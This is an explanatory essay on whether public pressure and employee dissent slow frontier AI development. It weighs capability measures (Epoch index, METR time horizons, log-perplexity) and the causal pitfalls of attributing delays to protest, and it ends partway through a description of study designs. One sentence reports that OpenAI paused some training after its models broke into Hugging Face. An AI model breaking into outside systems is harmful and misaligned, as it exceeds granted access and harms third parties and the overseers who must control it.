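# Whether public pressure and internal dissent slow frontier AI development

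## How pressure could reach capability work

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Frontier labs are the few companies that train models at or near that level, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Over the past few years these labs have faced open letters asking them to pause, street protests, copyright suits, opposition to data centres and objections from their own employees. Some objectors want slower progress, while others want payment for their work or no data centre near their homes. It is hard to settle whether any of this pressure slows the technology, partly because people mean different things by "slow".

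Public pressure covers demands from outside a lab, made through letters, protests, polls, lawsuits, boycotts or politics. Internal dissent is objection by a lab's own staff, ranging from argument in meetings to open letters and resignation. The two overlap in practice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government, rather than their managers, to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research.

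Public pressure and internal dissent matter here to the extent that they affect capability work, meaning the research, data collection, training and computing aimed at a more capable model. Labs also do safety work, which aims at models that people can control and criminals cannot easily misuse, and product work, which turns a model into something customers pay for. A protest can change a lab's products or published policies without affecting its capability work. The outcome to explain is the pace of development, meaning how fast the best available capability rises on a stated measure. Several measures exist, each with known flaws.

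### How a lab builds a frontier model

A lab begins by collecting and cleaning data, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the two long stages of training that follow. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

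Post-training refines the base model. One of its main techniques is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good outputs. Human raters may judge an answer, or a program may check whether code runs or a sum is correct. Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining, but it takes a lot of skilled labour. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

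A lab can release a model externally, to customers, or internally, to its own staff. Outsiders know very little about internal use.

In practice the stages overlap, and a lab can gain from one while another is paused. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, traces OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series to a single base model, GPT-4o, and attributes 18 months of improvement to post-training alone. A lab that postpones its next pretraining run can therefore keep improving its models for some time.

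### Researchers, data, compute and calendar time

Four inputs set the speed of capability work. Labs buy three of them, and most of their money comes from outside investors rather than current revenue, so anything that alarms investors can also affect those inputs.

Researchers matter because they find ways to get more from the same chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* through a quantity that researchers call effective compute:

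effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Algorithmic efficiency here is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a better method halves the compute needed, efficiency doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) bases its model of AI progress on the same product of compute and efficiency, and uses an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Multiplying these rates gives growth in effective compute of about fifteenfold a year.

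These figures allow a rough estimate of how much staff dissent could slow a lab. On a logarithmic axis, a tripling accounts for about two-fifths of a fifteenfold rise. If a lab loses a tenth of one year's algorithmic progress because some of its researchers quit or refuse certain work, it ends the year about 4% of a year behind schedule, or some two weeks. Other estimates put efficiency gains across the whole of training as high as tenfold a year, which would make the delay about three weeks. This calculation leaves out much, including the chance that the people who leave have the best ideas, but it suggests that a modest loss of staff at one lab, on its own, causes a delay of days or weeks.

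A lab that loses a tenth of its researchers does not necessarily make a tenth less progress. Epoch AI points out in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the number of researchers need not double the rate of progress, and the same reasoning applies to losses. AI systems also now do part of the research. A researcher's departure will slow progress only a little if these systems can do most of her work, but a lot if research comes to depend on judgement they lack. How far compute can replace researchers is an open empirical question. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records of four labs between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the result inconclusive.

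Data matters most for pretraining. A shortage of good data could hold capability back, but less so if, as some researchers think, most algorithmic progress comes from getting more out of the data a lab already has. Labs disclose almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to a shortage.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of the compute OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI estimates that labs facing slower growth in their total compute could keep expanding training runs at the old rate for another one to two years by giving training a larger share. That would leave less compute for experiments, so labs would later develop fewer new methods. A gigawatt-scale data centre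 takes about two years to build, so a project that local opponents block today does not reduce the compute available for this year's models.

Calendar time is a separate input to capability work because some steps cannot be shortened. A pretraining run lasts weeks whatever the budget, and an experiment that depends on another's result has to wait for it. A required test period or a voluntary pause uses up calendar time even when the developer keeps all its researchers and chips.

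### The chain from pressure to a later frontier

Pressure slowed frontier AI only if a lab responded to it, the response delayed a release or a training run, and that delay made the frontier advance later than it otherwise would have.

In a release delay, a lab withholds a finished model from customers but may keep using it. In a training delay, a training run starts late, stops or slows down. In a frontier delay, the world's best model reaches a given capability later than it otherwise would have. Unreleased models count toward the frontier, so a release delay by itself only keeps the public from seeing how far the frontier has advanced. It can still have indirect effects, because the lab earns less and weaker developers who train their models on the outputs of stronger ones have to wait for access to the new model.

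Two imaginary labs, A and B, are on course to reach the same capability in months 12 and 13. Two hundred researchers at lab A sign a letter asking their managers to wait three months before the next pretraining run.

The managers may hold a meeting, publish a page of safety principles and start the training run on the planned day, in which case the pressure gets a response but no delay. They may instead withhold the current model from customers for three months while staff use it to write code for its successor, which delays the release but not the training. Or they may grant the request in full and delay the run by three months. During that time, researchers at lab A run smaller experiments and more reinforcement learning on the old base model, which recovers one month. Lab A then arrives in month 14 instead of month 12. Lab B, which nobody petitioned, arrives in month 13, so the three-month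 concession delays the frontier by one month.

If lab B keeps to its schedule, the frontier is delayed by lab A's net delay or its original lead over lab B, whichever is smaller. A lab with no lead therefore cannot delay the frontier alone. But lab B might change its schedule. If it adopted the same pause, the frontier would be delayed by more than a month. If it instead hired lab A's disappointed signatories and arrived in month 11, the letter would have brought the frontier forward.

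Judging whether pressure slowed a lab also requires estimating what would have happened without it. If lab A's new chips were going to arrive three months late anyway, the letter delayed nothing, although its signatories will believe it did. Real cases are seldom clearer. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and denied that any security incident had prompted it. His denial does not settle how much months of public argument had contributed.

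### Why pressure could push either way

Pressure can remove an input to capability work, as when a researcher leaves the field or a court bars the use of a body of text. It can also move an input elsewhere inside the lab. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability teams to safety and security during its delay, with more than 100 further transfers under way. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes more than 100 people as already reassigned. Smaller-scale research has continued during the delay, so part of the capability effort is unaffected.

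Pressure can also help a lab recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and that after a few of them gave this reason to the companies they turned down, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. On this account, public concern about safety draws scarce recruits to the lab that looks most careful. That lab still builds frontier models, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, draws the harsher conclusion that a safety-minded lab which races leads the others to race as well. If he is right, some of the pressure for safety has sped up AI development.

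Investors' reactions are also hard to interpret. The Chinese version of a UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced the delay. A broker issued a favourable first rating on the same day, and the company joined an MSCI share index, so the rise is weak evidence that investors like slowing down. It does count against the assumption that they always punish it.

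### Futility and leverage

Many people think competition makes such pressure pointless. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez explains that in each week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win customers, investors and the best researchers, so no company wants to be the first to hold back. Rodriguez (2026) adds that since 2025, OpenAI's own safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Companies also have strong reasons to use the chips they have committed to pay for. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future.

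Yet Rodriguez uses the argument to recommend rules that bind every company at once, and the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* reason the same way. Competition is a strong reason to doubt that pressure on a single lab will slow the frontier, but a much weaker reason to doubt that pressure on a legislature would.

Few people can do frontier research and many firms want to hire them, which gives them bargaining power, a point that *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) takes from the researcher Haydn Belfield. The standard example is Google, whose employees pressed it in 2018 to leave Project Maven, a US military AI programme. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, but this success concerned work for a customer, not a training run. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) likewise lists employee objections, organised labour and fear for reputation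 among the reasons why organisations abandon AI systems, but most of those systems are far from the frontier. Scarcity can also limit the effect of dissent, because a researcher whom every lab wants can resign and quickly take her skills to a rival.

Public legitimacy lends more support to the second view, because labs depend on permissions they cannot buy from one another. They need land and power for data centres, courts that tolerate their use of other people's writing, and lawmakers who leave them alone. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how a local board ended a data-centre project in 2024 by removing data centres from its list of permitted land uses. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, argues that business loses power as an issue becomes more politically prominent. Such pressure can fall on all the labs in a country at once, which makes it harder for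 a lab to cite its rivals' schedules as a reason not to slow down, though foreign developers remain.

Different kinds of pressure affect capability work in different ways. Open letters, protests and polls can slow it only by persuading managers or lawmakers to delay it. Dissent inside a lab can change how hard researchers work and what they work on, while departures and hiring change how many researchers the lab has. Copyright suits can restrict a lab's data and, through settlements, reduce its money. Protest by writers, actors and artists can also restrict data, through contracts and licences, and can reduce demand for products. Opposition to data centres can limit compute, but only years later. AI laws mostly cause delays, by requiring tests before a lab may train or release a model, and a law that capped the size of training runs would limit compute directly.

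## Measuring the pace of capability work

Nobody can measure AI capability directly, so researchers looking for a delay in frontier development track test scores, the length of the tasks that models can finish, how well a model predicts text, the computing power used in training, and the time between record-setting models. Each measure has its own error, and the larger the error, the longer a delay must be for researchers to detect it.

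### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks (tests of AI models) stop being useful within a few years or even months. Once the best models score close to 100%, a benchmark no longer distinguishes them, and researchers write a harder one whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Its statistical method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or compute, so it does not build in a rising trend.

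The method adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores change as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the results of many models on many benchmarks. It then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

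A one-point gain on this scale raises scores more on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so a model has to gain about 13 points to go from a score of 20% to 80%. The same improvement takes about 35 points on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08.

The scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval spans about five months of progress at recent rates. Revisions to the method add a little more uncertainty. When Epoch AI changed its statistical approach in November 2026, scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index also covers only abilities that have benchmarks, and only models that outsiders can test.

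### Intervals between records

The table below lists Epoch AI's record holders on the index among reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It runs from the first such model in September 2024 to June 2026. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Release | Index score | Step (points) | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | – | – |
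| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 |
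| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 |

The median step between records is about 2.2 points and the median interval is 52 days, but both vary a great deal. Counting the days between records requires only a ranking and a calendar, but it ignores the size of each step, and a long wait often ends in a large one. Claude Fable 5 held the record for about twelve weeks, which might have looked like the beginning of a slowdown, until GPT-6 Astra scored 169 at the start of September 2026.

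GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for more than a little over three months. Companies also choose release dates for commercial reasons, and any rival's release can end a model's lead, so the time between new leaders may not reflect a delay at one lab.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR first built the measure. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a software developer a few seconds to research problems on which most experts need a full eight hours to make progress. It rated each task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs, then estimated how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time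 horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The figure is the time a human needs for the task, not the time the model spends on it. It depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first estimate for the model was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. The upper limit of the 50% estimate was above 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

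In 2026 the measure reached its upper limit. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it could place Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview only at "at least 16 hours". To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to half, METR needs enough tasks that are too long for the model, and it had run short of them. Above that limit, models that differ widely in ability could receive similar scores.

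### Log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure taken from inside the training process. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and during pretraining it learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the model's average error on text it has not trained on:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

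N is the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of this figure. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 before seeing each one. The probabilities multiply to 0.1, whose natural logarithm is −2.30. Dividing by three and changing the sign gives about 0.77. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

OpenAI calculates the figure on its own internal code. It reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Its models fell below 0.8 in 2026, and Pachocki says that groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems began with a model at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70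 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants labs to agree on common limits expressed partly in this measure.

The score depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10% more tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, log-perplexity drops from 1.00 to 0.91 with no gain in ability, which is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore warns against comparing scores across vocabularies. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to one would make real progress look smaller.

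Datasets cause a similar problem. Labs train on different mixtures of text and test on different samples, and Microsoft's AI chief has objected that their scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The same article cites Google DeepMind researchers who note that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no values from other labs, so there is nothing to compare yet.

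A more serious limitation is that log-perplexity misses whatever happens after pretraining. Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that the log-perplexity curve barely moved in the almost three years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the Epoch index rose from 126 to 153.

The curve steepened in 2026. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to long-running research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

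No one can convert a change in log-perplexity into months of progress, either. Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows how high it is. Pachocki expects smaller drops to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises smoothly and is clearly connected to capital spending. But outsiders have to estimate it, and Epoch AI has much less information about closed models, especially recent ones, which include most frontier models.

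Compute figures also leave out improvements in method. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Anyone tracking compute alone would have missed the acceleration and might also miss a slowdown.

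Outsiders can estimate the supply of chips more easily. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Chip supply is also weak evidence about pressure on the labs, because a chip counts the same whether it trains a model or serves customers during a training pause.

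### The trend while pressure grew

Epoch AI estimates that progress on its capabilities index sped up around April 2024. From then until the end of 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. A later analysis, with data to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

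Time horizons have also lengthened quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about three months. Later estimates are longer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months.

Impressions inside the labs do not always match the index. At the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. But the model's Pro version set a record of 161.7 on the index, more than a point above Epoch AI's trend line.

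In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days. Epoch AI's trend line predicted about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. Between the June and November records, the index rose at a rate of about 27 points a year, though a change in scoring method between them may account for a point or so of the gain. Epoch AI also cautions that Fable's score is a single data point.

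Open letters, protests and staff objections multiplied over these two years, but none of the measures shows the frontier slowing. METR found that Anthropic's pace doubled in the same months that its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, a coincidence that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that pressure has already slowed development sharply, but the frontier might have advanced even faster without it. If pressure had delayed the frontier by six weeks as of November, the record would have been about 176 without the delay, and the actual record would still have been well above the trend line.

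### How long a delay must be to stand out

At 15 index points a year, a six-week delay, the length of the one Anthropic announced in 2026, amounts to 15 × 6/52, or about 1.7 points. A model that would otherwise have scored 50% on both ARC-AGI and WeirdML would instead score about 41% and 47%, respectively. Eight of the twelve steps in the table of records are larger than 1.7 points.

The scatter of records around the trend line is a better yardstick than the steps. The thirteen records have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around Epoch AI's line, and Epoch AI combines this scatter with the uncertainty in the scores to give a range for the next record. For early December 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the 90% range is 165.2 to 175.0. A record would have to be more than 3.6 points below the line to fall below that range, and the frontier takes about three months to advance 3.6 points.

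Even a three-month delay would have only a 50% chance of being noticed, because the delayed model's score would vary around its new, lower expected value. For the score to fall below the range 19 times out of 20, the expected value would have to drop by nearly 10 points, the equivalent of a delay of about eight months.

Waiting for more records helps only a little. Averaging four of them cuts the scatter to about 0.6 points, but the trend line becomes less certain the further one extends it, and half a year past its last data point its standard error is about 0.9 points. The combined standard error is roughly one point. A six-week delay would then put the average about 1.7 standard errors below the line, when statisticians usually want about two. This calculation also assumes that the old trend would have continued without the delay.

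METR's time horizon is less sensitive to delays. If the horizon doubles every four months, a six-week delay leaves it 21% shorter than it would have been. A fix to METR's modelling in March 2026 had almost as large an effect, cutting the values of recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of METR's interval was more than four times the central estimate. Four times is two doublings, so the test could not distinguish Opus 4.5 from a model eight months more advanced. If the upper limit were only twice the estimate, the uncertainty would still be four months. For models with horizons above 16 hours, METR's current tasks could not detect a delay of any length.

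The acceleration inside Anthropic makes a delay even harder to detect. METR estimated that benchmark scores there had grown at 1.9 times the old rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. One year at the new pace therefore equals 18 to 34 months at the old one, a range of 16 months. At 1.9 times the old pace, a six-week delay loses about 11 weeks of old-pace progress, so the uncertainty about a year's progress is about six times as large as the effect of the delay.

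### The gap between public and internal models

Outside testers can usually score only the models that labs release, and labs hold stronger ones. METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models, known to it as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026 respectively. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, identifies Claude Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3. Fable 5.2, the record holder of 9 November, is the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. So when the public frontier jumped to 174, 6 to 14 weeks had passed since Model 3 finished training, and Anthropic already had a newer model.

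The time between training and release is at least as long as the delay in question, and the lab controls it. A lab could start a training run six weeks late, cut that time from 14 weeks to 8, and still launch on the original date, so no public measure would show the training delay. Conversely, a six-week release delay would look like a slowdown on public measures even if training had gone as planned.

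Including internal models also raised the estimate of Anthropic's pace. The company's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise steady. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included.

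METR's view from inside also has weaknesses. It gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's overall speed-up, warns that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It judged informal staff polls, in which employees put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, to be very weak evidence. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch index. Most of the benchmarks in that version are internal, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, so its scores do not translate directly into the public ones.

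Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also acknowledged that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the labs.

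OpenAI's log-perplexity curve is a second measure from inside a company, and Mowshowitz points out that it shows a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Neither disclosure covers Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The most direct evidence of a training delay would be a record of each run's planned start, actual start and finish dates. METR obtained approximate finish dates for three runs at one company, and the public indices contain no such dates.

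## Separating pressure from other causes

A slowdown that follows a protest is weak evidence that the protest caused it. People protest when something has alarmed them, and the same thing may also lead labs to slow down.

### Why timing misleads

Fast progress provokes pressure. For instance, Amodei called for a slower pace while Anthropic's own pace was doubling. Because of this reverse causation, comparing months of heavy pressure with quiet months would show faster progress in the heavy months, even if the pressure slowed the labs a little.

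Confounding is a separate problem, in which a third factor, most obviously a safety incident, causes both the pressure and the delay. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. The same incident would also give a lab its own reasons to stop. OpenAI paused some training in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it might have done so even if nobody outside the company had complained.

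A single delay can also have several causes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The stated cause is security, but a company under public scrutiny may set itself a higher security standard. If, for example, the work would have taken five weeks without public pressure and the company took seven, pressure could account for at most two weeks of the delay.

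The automation of AI research complicates any comparison within 2026. METR estimated that about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration comes from using AI in its own research, though Infobae notes that METR considers the figure very uncertain. That acceleration built up in the same months as the protests, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make protest appear to speed up AI development.

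### Secret plans and projects nobody hears about

Measuring a delay requires the original planned date, which labs rarely publish. Cancelled projects are even harder to study. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Shreya Chappidi and Jatinder Singh looked for AI systems that organisations had dropped. They searched 2,109 entries in a public repository of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped", which produced 143 candidates. They read these and kept 91, dated from 2016 to 2025. Organisations had abandoned 77 of the 91 after putting them into use, and only about 5% at the proposal stage.

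Those proportions probably reflect how the repository was compiled more than how organisations behave. It relies on public reports, and journalists seldom hear of systems that were never deployed. Chappidi and Singh make the same point about evidence that outside objections stopped a project. An earlier study they cite, by Johnson and colleagues, examined 40 public campaigns against algorithms and is also skewed toward systems already in use.

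Relying on public cases could bias an estimate of pressure's effect in either direction. These cases over-represent controversy, because controversy is how they became public, and this makes protest look more powerful than it is. But they also omit projects that managers quietly dropped because they expected a protest, which hides some of pressure's effect. Chappidi and Singh tried to fill this gap by surveying practitioners. They also asked about projects that went ahead when the respondent thought they should have stopped, which are needed to estimate how often objections fail.

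METR's report on Anthropic lists a 2022 model under the codename "Unreleased 2022", according to The Indian Express. A researcher would need the company's records from that year to find out whether safety concerns, commercial caution or a disappointing result kept it from customers.

### The year after GPT-4

The strongest apparent evidence that pressure works comes from 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and later that month a widely signed public letter asked labs to pause training of more powerful systems for six months. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 on its capabilities index. No model scored higher until 352 days after GPT-4's release, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024, with a score of 126.6.

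Epoch AI's trend for the period up to April 2024 is 8.3 points a year, which would have produced a gain of about 8.0. The naive estimate of the delay is

delay = time elapsed − (gain ÷ trend rate) = 352 days − (0.8 ÷ 8.3) years ≈ 318 days

or ten and a half months. The choice of trend makes little difference. The one-year step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 gives a rate of 7.2 points a year, and a line through the five records that preceded the letter gives about 14.6. The estimated delay stays between 10.3 and 10.9 months, because the index barely moved and almost the whole wait counts as delay whatever the rate.

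This figure is too large to be the letter's effect. If every lab had complied on the first day, the letter would have delayed the frontier by about six months, unless stopping and restarting added several more. Something else must explain most of the plateau.

Measurement error may explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7 for GPT-4 and from 118.3 to 131.0 for Claude 3 Opus. If these are 90% intervals with independent errors, the 7.3-point shortfall is only slightly more than one standard error. METR's time horizons are consistent with the index but equally rough: 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 8.6 minutes for a later version of GPT-4, and 6.4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, which came out after both.

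Models released in 2023 are weak evidence of the letter's effect, because labs had made most of the decisions behind them before it appeared. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the end of a two-year research effort, The Decoder reports. A halt in spring 2023 should have shown up in the models of 2024, but Epoch AI's best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024.

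No frontier lab announced that it had stopped in response to the letter. The nearest thing to compliance was a remark in April 2023 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But Altman also criticized the letter, and a lab that has just released the world's best model may have ordinary reasons for not yet training a successor. The letter may have caused a delay, but his remark doesn't show that it did.

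Other labs kept improving their models. Anthropic gained 7.4 points in under eight months between Claude 2, which scored 119.2 in July 2023, and Claude 3 Opus. Meta's best score rose from 109.0 in February 2023 to 119.1 in April 2024, or nearly nine points a year. Both labs matched or beat the frontier's earlier rate of improvement while the frontier did not advance. Catching up is easier than leading, but a general halt would have held these labs back too.

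Compute is a more plausible cause, though the evidence is thin. World AI computing capacity was growing quickly in 2023, but chips that arrive late in a year cannot train that year's models. The amount of compute used to train released models also changed little. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, almost two years later, at 3.4 × 10²⁵. This could reflect scarce chips or a preference for models that are cheap to run. Epoch AI's figure for Claude 3 Opus, 1.6 × 10²⁵, is not independent evidence, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's benchmark scores, which are what compute is supposed to explain.

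OpenAI's log-perplexity curve is the best evidence about what happened inside the leading lab, and Mowshowitz reads it as nearly flat from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. If the 2023 letter caused that flat stretch, its influence must have lasted almost three years and then ended in early 2026, even though pressure on the labs was growing that year.

A simpler explanation is that larger pretraining runs were no longer improving models as much as expected. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that*, argued that GPT-4.5 was in effect the long-awaited GPT-5 and that it showed the limits of pretrained models. The index scores support his second point. GPT-4.5 scored 137.2 in February 2025, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

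Frontier scores also recovered. A line from GPT-4 rising 8.3 points a year reaches 140.5 in mid-December 2024, when o1 scored 142.3. The letter may still have delayed OpenAI's next large training run by some weeks, but the public record can be explained without it, and a delay that short would not show up in these data.

### Designs that could work

**Interrupted time series.** The researcher fits a trend before an event, extends it, and checks whether later observations depart from it:

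score = a + b·t + c·D + d·(t − T)·D + error

T is the date of the event, and D is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient c measures a sudden drop or jump, and d measures a change in the rate of progress. The method works only if there are many comparable observations on both sides of T and no other cause takes effect at the same time.

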